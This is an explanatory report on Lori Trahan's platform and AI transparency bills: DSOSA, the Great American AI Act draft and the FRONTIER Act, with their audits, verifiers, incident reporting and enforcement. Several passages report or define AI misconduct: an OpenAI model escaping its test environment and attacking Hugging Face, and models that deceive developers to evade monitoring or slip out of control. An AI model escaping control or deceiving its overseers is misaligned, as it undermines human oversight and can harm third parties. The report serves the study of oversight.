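# Lori Trahan on AI transparency, independent audits and federal regulation

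## Who is Lori Trahan, and what did she want online platforms to disclose?

Lori Trahan is a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives who has written bills on what technology companies must reveal about their products, first for social media platforms and, since 2026, for developers of artificial intelligence. She has represented Massachusetts's Third District since January 2019 and sits on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles much of the chamber's technology legislation. According to the note that introduces one of her hearing statements, *Honorable Lori Trahan* (2025), her subcommittees there were Health; Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade; and Oversight and Investigations. She grew up in Lowell. According to her office's *Lori Trahan Biography*, she started in Congress as a scheduler for Representative Marty Meehan and worked her way up to chief of staff.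 In 2005 she joined ChoiceStream, a marketing software company, according to *Lori Trahan*, a profile by Iowa State University's Catt Center. Her office's 2023 biography describes her as the only female executive at the tech company where she worked. She later co-founded a consulting firm, and she won her seat in 2018.

Trahan's AI bills have a Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte of California, who chaired the House's bipartisan AI task force in 2024. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), wrote that Trahan also served on the task force. This appears to be a mistake, because she is not on the list of 24 names that Speaker Mike Johnson's office (2024) published when the group formed in February of that year, or on the list that Hakeem Jeffries's office published in December in *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024).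 Trahan came to AI legislation through her work on social media.

### Some terms

A bill is a proposed law that a member of Congress has formally introduced. It receives a number, and the House refers it to the committees that deal with its subject. Most bills go no further, because committees don't have to vote on them. A discussion draft is a text that members publish so that other people can criticise it before anyone introduces it. Trahan and Obernolte released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft on June 4, 2026. In July they introduced a narrower bill developed from it, the FRONTIER Act.

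In an independent audit, an outside body checks whether a company does what the law and its own safety commitments require. Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law, either partly or completely. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reviewed the history of federal regulation and found that Congress rarely takes over a whole policy area and usually leaves part of it to the states.

### The Social Media DATA Act

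In May 2021 Trahan and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, introduced a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Social Media DATA Act* (2021). Its main rule would require any website or app that sold advertising space and had more than 100 million monthly users to keep a searchable library of its advertisements. The library would cover every advertiser who spent $500 or more in a year. It would be open to academic researchers and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency.

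Each entry would show the advertisement, its price, how it was targeted, the audience the advertiser aimed at and the audience that saw it. Platforms would have to calculate the make-up of both audiences by the same method. Otherwise, an outsider could hardly tell whether a job advertisement meant for everyone had reached mostly men. The *Social Media DATA Act Two Pager* from Trahan's office lists discrimination first among the subjects of study, ahead of the manipulation of young people and election interference.

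At the time, researchers depended on the data platforms chose to give them. Digiday's *Cheat Sheet* on the bill opened with Princeton researcher Orestis Papakyriakopoulos, who was still waiting for political advertising data he had requested from Facebook months earlier. It also reported advertisers' concern that an open ad library could expose their campaign strategies.

### The Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act

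Trahan included a similar advertising library in a much larger bill, the Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act (DSOSA), which she introduced on February 18, 2022 with Adam Schiff and Sean Casten. Her office's *Fact Sheet* said the bill was needed because social media companies had for years told the government, "Trust us, we have processes to keep users safe," and the government had no power to hold them to that promise. DSOSA would have given that power to a new bureau inside the FTC.

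The bill, the *Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act of 2022* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2022), sorts services by size. Each service would have to meet the duties in its own row of the table and in every row above it.

| Service | Which ones | Duties added at this size |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting service | Stores users' material; the owner has sales or a market value above $2.5 million | Public rules on what users may post, with past versions; a public transparency report at least once a year |
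| Covered platform | Spreads users' material to the public; at least 10 million average monthly US users | An appeals system for removed posts and suspended accounts; data access for certified researchers |
| Large covered platform | The same, with at least 66 million | Transparency reports at least every quarter; a yearly risk report; a yearly independent audit; a feed option without personal data; an advertising library and a stream of widely seen posts |

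The FTC would recount users at least every two years and adjust the thresholds to keep them near 3 percent and 20 percent of the population. The comments section of an online newspaper would not count, because it is only secondary to the news. The bill outlined most duties and left the details to FTC regulations, due between one and two years after enactment.

The transparency reports were for the public. A company would count its moderation actions by type and reason, and explain how it had found the offending material, such as through staff, AI software or user reports. It would list government requests to remove content or hand over user data, separating legally binding requests from the rest, and show how many users appealed and how often it reversed its decisions. It would also have to report how much users had been exposed to content that was illegal or broke the platform's own rules,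 and whether the platform's algorithm had recommended it. Exposure may be the most useful number in the report because, unlike a count of removals, it gives some idea of what moderators missed.

Only the largest platforms would have to assess risks. At least once a year, each would examine three kinds of "systemic risk": the spread of illegal content, goods or activity; discrimination against people for traits such as race, sex or disability; and malfunction or manipulation of the service, including its amplification of rule-breaking content that harmed public health, minors, elections or public security. The company would then have to document "with particularity" what it had done about each risk it found. The section lists many possible measures, such as testing a product against misuse before release, changing the recommendation algorithm, hiring more moderators and adapting features to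 children's ages, but it does not make any of them compulsory.

Trahan's office listed a duty to "publish" risk assessments in its fact sheet, but under the bill text, companies would submit them to the FTC. These reports would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone request federal records. The public would get a yearly FTC report on the risks across all large platforms.

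The audit was meant to make the record trustworthy. Each large platform would obtain one every year from an organization independent of it, with proven expertise in risk management and the technical ability to do the work. As her office's *Section-by-Section* summary of the bill also sets out, the auditor would give an opinion on whether the company had

- described every systemic risk it knew of and had to report,
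- used adequate procedures to find, assess and report risks,
- carried out the countermeasures it had documented,
- published an accurate and thorough transparency report, and
- obeyed the rules on researcher access.

The auditor would have to recommend improvements to the countermeasures but would not have to give an opinion on whether they were enough. Its report would go to the FTC. The drafting also left a timing problem, because the FTC would have had one year to write the audit rules but eighteen months to write the rules for the risk reports that the auditors were supposed to check.

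Users would gain some control over recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which posts a person sees and in what order. A large platform would have to explain in its terms of service which inputs mattered most and how it collected or inferred the personal information that the algorithm used. It would have to offer a feed that used none of that information, except for details such as language or location, and either make this feed the default or display the option prominently. The FTC could also require separate consent for each sensitive category of data.

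Researchers would need certification to get access to platforms' data. A university or nonprofit would first qualify as a host for three years at a time, and its researchers would then apply individually for one-year certificates. They would promise to keep the data secure, not to try to identify the people in it, and to make their results public. The FTC would decide what data the platforms had to share, with the most sensitive material open to the fewest people. That data could include companies' internal studies, archives of removed posts, records of who saw what, and the goals engineers had tuned the algorithms to meet. Platforms would strip identifying details from private posts, health and biometric information and anything about children under 13. Users with private profiles could opt out. The bill also barred government bodies from forcing researchers to hand over the data and protected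 researchers from lawsuits if they set up test accounts or collected data that users had agreed to donate.

### One platform's year

Suppose that a video service has 80 million monthly users in the United States, that all the FTC's rules are in force, and that the service becomes a large covered platform on January 1. (The sequence here is invented. The bill fixes how often things happen, and the FTC would have set the dates.)

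In January the company adds the explanation of its algorithm to its terms and puts a switch for the unpersonalised feed on the main screen. In April it publishes its first quarterly report. The exposure figures show heavy viewing of videos that promote self-starvation, which the company's rules forbid, and most of the views came from recommendations. An unreleased internal study shows that many of the viewers were under 16.

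The risk report is due in the summer. Because the company knows about the problem, it has to describe it, explain the algorithm's role, and document that engineers lowered the ranking of such videos in May in response. In the autumn, the auditor uses whatever internal documents the FTC's rules entitle it to see to check whether the May change went into the live system and whether the numbers in the latest quarterly report are right. If the company left the study's findings out of its risk report, the auditor's opinion should reveal the omission to the FTC. Even without an auditor, leaving out a material fact would violate the act.

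Meanwhile, a certified team at a university has obtained exposure data and publishes its own estimate of how many teenagers saw the videos. The public might learn about the problem in detail only through this kind of research. By December the company has published three quarterly transparency reports and will publish the fourth in January. It has also sent the FTC a risk report, an audit report and a guide to the data it holds. Outsiders have read the three transparency reports, the public version of the advertising library and the researchers' paper.

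### The fate of the bills, and the free speech objection

Neither bill came to a vote. The DATA Act was sent to a subcommittee at the end of May 2021 and went no further, according to LegiScan's *US HB3451*. DSOSA had a hearing on March 1, 2022, described in the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Hearing on "Holding Big Tech Accountable"* (2022). Trahan argued there that a few companies had "optimized their platforms solely for ad revenue", as quoted in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *House Subcommittee on Energy and Commerce Hosts Less than Festive Parade* (2022). LegiScan's *US HB6796* lists five sponsors for DSOSA, all Democrats, and no action after the referral to a subcommittee. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended on January 3, 2023. In January 2026, Senator Coons's office was promoting a similar Senate bill, with an advertising library, moderation statistics,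 data on viral content and descriptions of ranking algorithms.

Any such law must comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to forbid it. In *The Constitutionality of Mandating Editorial Transparency*, the legal scholar Eric Goldman (2022) argued that regulators can't verify a platform's disclosures without second-guessing its decisions about what to publish. Platforms that expect this will start making the decisions regulators prefer, he argued, which has the same effect on speech as open censorship. DSOSA was open to this criticism because it gave auditors the job of checking the disclosures.

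Later court rulings gave the objection more weight. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed a lower court's refusal to block a California law that required large social media companies to report their moderation policies to the state. Judge Milan Smith wrote for the panel, which found that the reporting rule probably compelled non-commercial speech and violated the First Amendment, as Communications Daily reported in *9th Circuit Deals Setback to Calif. Social Media Transparency Law* (2024). In a separate case about children's online safety, the same court ruled against a duty on businesses to "opine on and mitigate" the risk that children would see harmful material, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press had urged. DSOSA would have required something similar in its risk reports.

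Defenders of disclosure reply that it serves free speech. The Knight First Amendment Institute, in *How the Supreme Court Could Encourage Platform Transparency*, pointed out that the Supreme Court has long seen value in rules that inform the public, and argued that lawmakers could deal with problems on platforms better if they knew what was happening there. The law professor Olivier Sylvain (2026), in *Transparency as a Regulatory Duty*, also counts disclosure's effect on companies' behaviour as a benefit. He and Goldman agree that mandatory disclosure changes what companies do, but disagree about whether the government may seek that change where the companies' decisions concern speech.

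The reply probably protects some parts of DSOSA better than others. The advertising library consists of records a platform already keeps, and the bill would not have required it to collect more. A risk report would require a company to judge contested speech, which is much closer to what the Ninth Circuit rejected. The law is still unsettled, and *First Amendment Tech Transparency Roadmap*, Becca Branum's (2025) guide for lawmakers drafting such rules, called the precedents "rapidly developing and often contradictory".

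Trahan has since applied her complaint about platforms to AI. In a Boston Globe op-ed of June 12, 2026, which her office excerpted the same day, she described a small number of companies racing to build the technology. "They ask us to trust them while they write the rules," she wrote. Her staff had written much the same about social media companies in 2022. "We've seen this movie before," she continued. She argued that lawmakers had spent two decades "playing catch-up to social media giants" and that the public was still suffering the consequences.

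## What should AI developers have to disclose, and who should check it?

Trahan began negotiating an AI bill with Obernolte after the AI company Anthropic unveiled its Mythos model in 2026. In an op-ed for CommonWealth Beacon, a Massachusetts news site, she wrote that Mythos could identify thousands of vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser, and that competitors were racing to catch up. She wrote that no federal law governed how companies built or tested such models, and that no independent auditor verified the largest companies' safety claims.

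Trahan opened the op-ed with the Brooks Brothers clothing factory in Haverhill, in the Merrimack Valley, which closed in 2020 after decades of offshoring and automation had weakened American manufacturing. She wrote that the workers had needed Congress to act years before they lost their jobs. She used the closure, along with financial derivatives and social media, to argue that Congress tends to act too late. AI did not close the factory, so the example is not evidence of how many jobs AI will destroy.

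In July an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed three incidents of its own that it had failed to detect for months, according to a letter to Speaker Johnson from the Office of Rep. Casar. On September 16 Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, wrote to House leaders with eight other members, three of them Republicans. They called the incidents "warning shots" and asked the leaders to advance AI bills that members of both parties had already prepared, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

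The FRONTIER Act came out of seven weeks of revisions to the June draft, not out of the attack. But Trahan and Obernolte introduced the bill on July 23, the week the news broke. Their co-sponsor Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited an AI system's escape that week in the announcement (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). On September 1 Trahan urged the Energy and Commerce Committee to take up the bill, calling existing federal governance "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*, 2026).

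### Which developers the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), used the same figure but sorted companies differently. The July thresholds are current, and each company would also have the duties of the tiers in the rows above its own.

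| Tier | July bill (current) | June draft | Duties added in the July bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained a frontier model or started to | The same, with revenue above $50 million in the previous year | A public report on each new model; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | A public safety framework; a yearly compliance audit; quarterly summaries of risks from internal use; registration |
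| Very large frontier developer | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | No such tier | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

Because a developer counts as large only if it meets both tests, a laboratory that spent $10 billion on research and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. It would have to report incidents, but it would not need a safety framework or an audit. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If researchers found ways to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the law to those models.

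### What counts as a catastrophe or an incident

A catastrophic risk, in the bill, is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

- giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
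- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The July bill added cyber weapons, which the June draft had left off the list. But it excludes information available elsewhere in a similar form, and it does not count a fall in share prices as property damage.

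This is much narrower than the "systemic risks" in DSOSA, which included discrimination and harm to minors. A chatbot that encouraged one teenager to self-harm would fall far below the threshold.

Companies would have to report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four events:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), or alters or steals them;
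- a catastrophic risk results in actual harm;
- the developer loses control of the model;
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke deception.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, pointed out that three of these require no harm, so the government could learn about near misses. The June draft had a shorter list, but it included any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". The July bill dropped that item, so a company whose safeguard failed without further consequences might not have to tell anyone. The bill also does not define loss of control. A company whose model briefly left a test environment would have to decide for itself whether that counted.

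A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one occurred. The June draft allowed 15 days from discovery. Under both texts, a developer has 24 hours to tell law enforcement about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### What developers would publish

Every frontier developer would publish a report on a new or substantially modified model by the day it releases the model. The bill calls this a transparency report, and Obernolte's office calls it a model card, the usual name in the industry. It gives the release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any general restrictions. It also lists each assessment of catastrophic risk the company made under its safety framework, with the results and how far outsiders took part. The smallest frontier developers do not need a safety framework,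 so their reports might contain no risk assessment.

In its safety framework, a large developer would state the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model has dangerous capabilities. It would also explain how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally, how it protects the weights, and how it responds to incidents. The developer would choose the thresholds, subject to minimum requirements from the Commerce Department. It would have to follow its framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, and it would have 30 days to publicly justify any significant change to the framework.

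Companies could redact trade secrets, security details and anything that might endanger the public. They would have to explain each redaction and send Commerce the full version, a duty that the June draft did not include. Normally every three months, they would also send Commerce a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. Without these summaries, officials might know little about a powerful model that a company was using but had not released.

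### How the audits would work

Under the June draft, a single licensed verifier would have checked whether a large developer obeyed the rules and whether its safeguards were good enough. The July bill splits these checks into separate audits.

| | Compliance audit | Verifier's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Large and very large developers | Very large developers only |
| Main question | Did the company follow its safety framework? | Do the framework and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough? |
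| Who accredits the auditor | No one, but the auditor must have demonstrated competence | The Commerce Department, through a licence |
| Who pays | The company, which may not tie payment to the results | The company hires the verifier; Commerce writes the conflict-of-interest rules |
| Access | Records, staff, systems and unredacted documents, as far as reasonably necessary | The same; the verifier must report any material limit on access |
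| How often | Once a year | At least every six months |

The verifiers would have a harder job than DSOSA's auditors, who did not have to say whether a platform's countermeasures were sufficient. A verifier would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The bill does not set a method for this comparison. Each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods when applying for a licence, and Commerce would decide whether they were adequate.

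The trade group NetChoice objected to the June version. Its policy director said the "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets and private records at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill gives companies some protection. They can require compliance auditors to read documents on company premises and restrict their note-taking, and can impose narrower security rules on verifiers.

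When a verifier finds a weakness, it sends its report to the company and to Commerce at the same time, so the company cannot negotiate over the wording first. The company then has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will respond to the recommendations. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether the planned response is enough. By day 30, the company must send Commerce the main findings and the opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original report. If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can issue an emergency order.

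Below that level, the company may have more freedom than this schedule suggests. The bill sets penalties for refusing access, missing a report or misleading Commerce, but not for rejecting a verifier's advice, although Commerce could make some corrections compulsory through regulations. The company also decides whether to release a model. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued that this leaves the cost-benefit analysis to companies with a strong incentive to release risky systems. The verifier repeats the analysis for very large developers, but its report may come months after the release.

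### Can private auditors be independent?

Trahan wrote in CommonWealth Beacon that "the federal government cannot verify every AI model itself, nor should it try." She wanted the government to accredit private organizations that would work inside the AI companies and call in federal and state enforcers when needed. Her office added in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that private organizations are more agile than a regulator and can use the same kinds of technology as the companies. Daniel King, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, made the related argument that a law that licenses verifiers, instead of prescribing technical standards, can stay useful as the technology changes.

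In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, staff of the policy group Fathom say they developed the idea. Fathom expects competition to improve verifiers' methods, but it could also make them worse. Only a handful of companies would be in the top tier, so a verifier that lost one client might lose much of its income. The companies would choose their own verifiers, and the bill does not stop them from replacing a strict one with a lenient one. Finance had this problem before the 2008 crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities.

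Under the bill, a verifier applying for a licence must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and Commerce must revoke the licence if that independence is compromised. Commerce must also revoke it if models the verifier approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards. The July bill makes an exception if the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which gives verifiers a good reason to report problems in writing. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent.

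One gap is that the ban on tying an auditor's pay to the results applies to compliance audits, but the section on licensed verifiers has no equivalent. Commerce could add one by regulation, though it would be simple to put in the statute. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless a victim can prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This may help attract verifiers, but it removes one reason for them to be careful.

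The protections seem stronger against a verifier that hides a problem than against one that fails to look carefully. Because catastrophes are rare, a lax verifier could keep its licence for years before anyone noticed. The best remedy in the bill is probably Commerce's power to order another assessment to check the findings.

The arrangement also depends on there being qualified verifiers. Very large developers would not have to hire one until a year after Commerce licensed the first verifier with capacity for the work, and ARI expects the market to take years to develop. In *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports the bill and asks for clearer auditing provisions. The compliance audit provisions could be clarified first, since one clause gives Commerce a redacted copy of the report and another appears to entitle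 it to the full text.

### One incident, from discovery to disclosure

In a hypothetical case with the bill fully in force, security staff at a very large developer find evidence at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 5, 2029, that an intruder has copied a frontier model's weights. The theft is a critical safety incident even if no one has used the stolen copy. The company has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to report it to the Commerce Department through a confidential channel. In the report, the company gives the date of the incident, explains why it qualifies, and states whether it involved internal use of the model. The company can amend the report later. Commerce must review the report, and state attorneys general who have opted in also receive it.

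A week after the discovery, the verifier decides that its last report, which found the company's security adequate, is no longer valid. It has seven days to send a supplemental report to Commerce and the company, and does so on March 19. The company must tell the verifier by March 26 how it will fix the problem. The verifier then has up to seven days to give its opinion on the plan, and the company must send its response and that opinion to Commerce by April 9.

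The public may still know nothing about the theft, because the duty to publish covers a verifier's regular reports but not its supplemental ones. If the next regular report arrives on June 30, the company must post a summary and a redacted copy by July 30. Readers might learn that the verifier found a weakness in the company's security, but the company could redact the details to protect its systems. Commerce's yearly report to Congress, due by January 1, 2030, would include the theft only in anonymous, combined figures.

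Government officials would therefore hear about the theft within three days, but the public might never learn which company had lost its model. Secrecy is useful because early publicity could help other attackers, but it fits poorly with Houchin's statement, in the release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The bill could require a short public notice once the company had fixed the security flaw.

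### Training data and model behaviour

Trahan's AI proposals contain very little about training data, the material a model learns from. The FRONTIER Act's model report has no entry for it. The June draft would have created a voluntary template for describing AI models, which might have included the training data's cutoff date. A verifier could presumably examine the data if an assessment required it, but the public would not see the results.

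The June draft would also have overridden AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to post summaries of their training data. Trahan's office explained that the law applies to companies of every size, including startups and open-source developers, and that the draft would focus transparency on frontier companies. That is a reason to exempt small developers, but it does not explain why the largest ones should also be exempt, and the draft gave them no requirement to replace the summaries. The July bill overrides less state law and may leave AB 2013 in force.

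She has asked for more on model behaviour, but nearly all of it concerns catastrophe. Developers would publish the results of their risk assessments and report serious deception or loss of control. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the model report as covering a model's "capabilities", but that word is not in the bill's list of required contents. A company also would not have to publish the rules it trains a model to follow in ordinary conversations, or how often the model breaks them. DSOSA, by contrast, would have made large platforms explain the main inputs to their recommendation algorithms.

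### Whistleblowers and layoffs

Employees may know about a problem long before an auditor does. Trahan wrote in CommonWealth Beacon that the most powerful AI companies should not be able to silence whistleblowers. The June draft barred employers from punishing current or former employees and contractors who reported violations of federal AI law to regulators, Congress or their own managers. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, and could usually go to court if the department had not decided the case within 180 days. Remedies included reinstatement and double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

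The July bill has no such section. ARI objected that it gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. That is slightly too strong, because any member of the public, including an employee, could use the confidential channel for critical safety incidents. But an employee who discovered that the company was ignoring its safety framework would often have no incident to report. Commerce would have to review reports from developers but not those from the public. ARI's criticism is right about the protection Trahan had called for, because the bill offers no remedy to an employee who loses a job for speaking up.

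The same thing happened to her proposal on layoffs. The federal WARN Act requires employers with 100 or more employees to give 60 days' notice of certain mass layoffs. According to *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*, an analysis by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, the June draft would have required the notice to state when AI was a "substantial factor". Trahan and Obernolte argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that this information would let workers, schools and lawmakers respond with facts instead of guesses. Its value would depend on employers' honesty, since a company that cut staff after buying AI software could still blame costs, as Brooks Brothers did in Haverhill.

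The FRONTIER Act also omits the layoff rule. Trahan's office described the July bill as an update of the draft's "Commerce-focused portions", which probably explains both omissions, since whistleblower complaints and layoff notices fall under labor law.

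## Which agency should enforce the rules?

In 2022 Trahan wanted the FTC to enforce her rules for online platforms. Both of her 2026 AI proposals give the main job to the Commerce Department, whose head the president can fire at any time.

### The proposed FTC bureau

DSOSA, a U.S. House bill, would have given the FTC six months to set up a Bureau of Digital Services Oversight and Safety. The bureau would have needed at least 500 positions, including 80 technologists, 80 "sociotechnical experts" and 15 constitutional lawyers. The sociotechnical experts could include psychologists, ethicists, statisticians and child development scholars. The director could hire people outside the civil service rules and pay them as much as a cabinet secretary earns.

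The bill authorized $500 million a year for the bureau. The FTC then had about 1,100 employees and a budget under $400 million, so the bureau would have increased the agency's staff by almost half and more than doubled its funding. But an authorization only sets a ceiling, and Congress would still have had to provide the money in a spending law.

A company that broke the act would have faced the same penalties as one that broke an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC could have taken these penalty cases to court with its own lawyers. Normally it has to offer such cases to the Justice Department first.

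The bill also urged the FTC to keep studying platforms under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information from companies without first suspecting a violation. Eleven other agencies, including the Education Department and the Federal Election Commission, could have asked the FTC to investigate a platform under their own laws. At least 15 research fellows would have had access to the section 6(b) material but could not have worked on enforcement cases.

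The bill also had a section on best-practice guidance. The FTC would have advised researchers on what data they could get and helped platforms comply with the data-sharing rules.

### The December 2025 agenda

Trahan returned to enforcement on December 11, 2025, when a House subcommittee was considering 18 bills on children's safety online. She thought the bills were too weak and proposed a three-part agenda. Trahan (2025), in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, put antitrust reform first, including breaking up monopolies and setting rules that would let people move their data between services. Her second proposal was a federal privacy law to limit the collection and sale of personal data.

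The third part was "independent and well-funded enforcement". "Laws without enforcement are just words on paper," Trahan said, and she asked Congress to preserve regulators' independence and fund them to do their jobs. She didn't name an agency, but her office's release, *Trahan Calls Out Unserious Effort to Protect Kids Online*, called for strengthening the independence of "regulators like the Federal Trade Commission".

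The FTC's independence was already in doubt. In March 2025 President Trump had removed both Democratic commissioners, although the agency's founding law allows removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trahan did not mention the removals in this speech or propose a budget for the agency.

### From the FTC to Commerce

Six months later, the June draft would have put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an existing office in the Commerce Department, in charge of AI safety. CAISI would have tested frontier models, written voluntary standards and licensed the private verifiers. The Commerce Secretary would have chosen its director. According to an FAQ from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, which then received $15 million. Her office's summary of the draft said the authorization would cover 2027 to 2029.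 It also said CAISI could charge fees to verifiers and large developers and pay technical experts above the normal federal pay scale.

The July bill, which does not mention CAISI, gives most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the regulations, license verifiers, receive incident reports and keep a public register of large developers. The Under Secretary would also settle disputes over whether a company had redacted too much of a verifier's report.

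| | 2022 platform bill | June 2026 draft | July 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office in charge | New bureau in the FTC | CAISI, in Commerce | New Under Secretary, in Commerce |
| Who chooses its head | The FTC's commissioners | The Commerce Secretary | The Commerce Secretary |
| Staffing | At least 500 positions; special hiring and pay powers | Special hiring and pay powers | No provision |
| Money authorized | $500 million a year | $100 million a year for three years, plus fees | None; fees cover only the cost of registration |
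| Who sues companies | The FTC | Federal and state attorneys general | Federal and state attorneys general |

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill creates this position in a single line of its definitions. The president appoints the department's other under secretaries and the Senate must confirm them, but the Secretary alone would appoint this one. The critique attributes the difference to an oddity in the position's title, since the June draft also let the Secretary choose CAISI's director. It treats the lack of funding and hiring powers as the more serious problem. Within 180 days of enactment, the new official would have to build an office, issue three sets of regulations and open the reporting channels.

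Congress could still strengthen CAISI's role through another bill. A June text from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation in the Commerce Department within 60 days of enactment. The FRONTIER Act does not mention that center either, so if both became law, someone would have to decide how to divide the work between the two offices.

Trahan's office does not explain the move from the FTC to Commerce in its FAQ or in its summaries of the two texts. The office's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"* describes the July bill as an update of the June text, which explains what she kept but not why she first chose Commerce.

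The July bill gives the FTC no role. Her office's FAQ on the June draft did not name it among the agencies that would work with CAISI, although the list ended with "other federal agencies and departments as appropriate". The July bill does not amend the FTC's founding law, so the agency would presumably keep its general power over deceptive business practices, which it might be able to use against a company that misled customers about a model's safety. But it would not receive the incident reports or the verifiers' findings, which could make such a case hard to build.

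### Penalties and lawsuits

Under the U.S. House text of the July bill, the Under Secretary could not take a company to court. The U.S. Attorney General could, and in most cases so could state attorneys general who had opted in to receive the reports.

| Violation | Maximum penalty | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the rules on safety frameworks, compliance audits, model reports or incident reports | $1 million per violation per day | Federal and state attorneys general |
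| Breaking a very large developer's duties on verification | $1 million per violation per day | Federal and state attorneys general |
| Failing to register, filing false registration details or not paying the fee | $10,000 per day (a fixed sum) | Federal and state attorneys general |
| Disobeying an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day; for willful violations, also a criminal fine of up to $1 million and ten years in prison | U.S. Attorney General only |

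At $1 million a day, a violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million. That would be a serious penalty for a company that only just qualified as very large, with average revenue of about $1.7 billion a year. Failing to register for a year would cost $3.65 million, at $10,000 a day, or about 1 percent of what the smallest developer that counts as large spends on AI in a year. But the $1 million penalty seems to apply to the whole section of the bill that contains the registration rule, so the drafters should make clear which figure they mean.

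The June draft also included fines of up to $1 million a day and a role for the states. Her office called the states' role "cooperative federalism" and said it meant that "the federal government isn't a single point of failure". DLA Piper noted that the draft's transparency and audit rules would have expired after three years. The July bill sets no expiry date.

State attorneys general would have less freedom than the tables suggest. Suppose Massachusetts has opted in and, in March, sues a developer for ignoring the developer's own safety framework. The state normally has to notify the U.S. Attorney General and the Under Secretary before it files, and the U.S. Attorney General can join the case. If the federal government sues in May over the same violations, the state's case stops. It can resume only if the federal case ends in a dismissal that does not settle the matter. A lenient federal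 settlement might therefore end the state's case.

### Emergency orders and the September appeal

The July bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The June draft would have required a verifier that found such a risk to refer it to the attorney general for enforcement. Under the July bill, the referral would go to the Secretary, who would have to consult the Under Secretary but could overrule that official's advice.

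The process would start with a provisional order, which could last up to 45 days. The company would usually get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order was issued, unless the danger was too urgent. It would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and reach a decision. A final order would require a written finding based on facts. It would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. By default, the orders would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

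A company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Until then, courts could hear only constitutional objections. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days.

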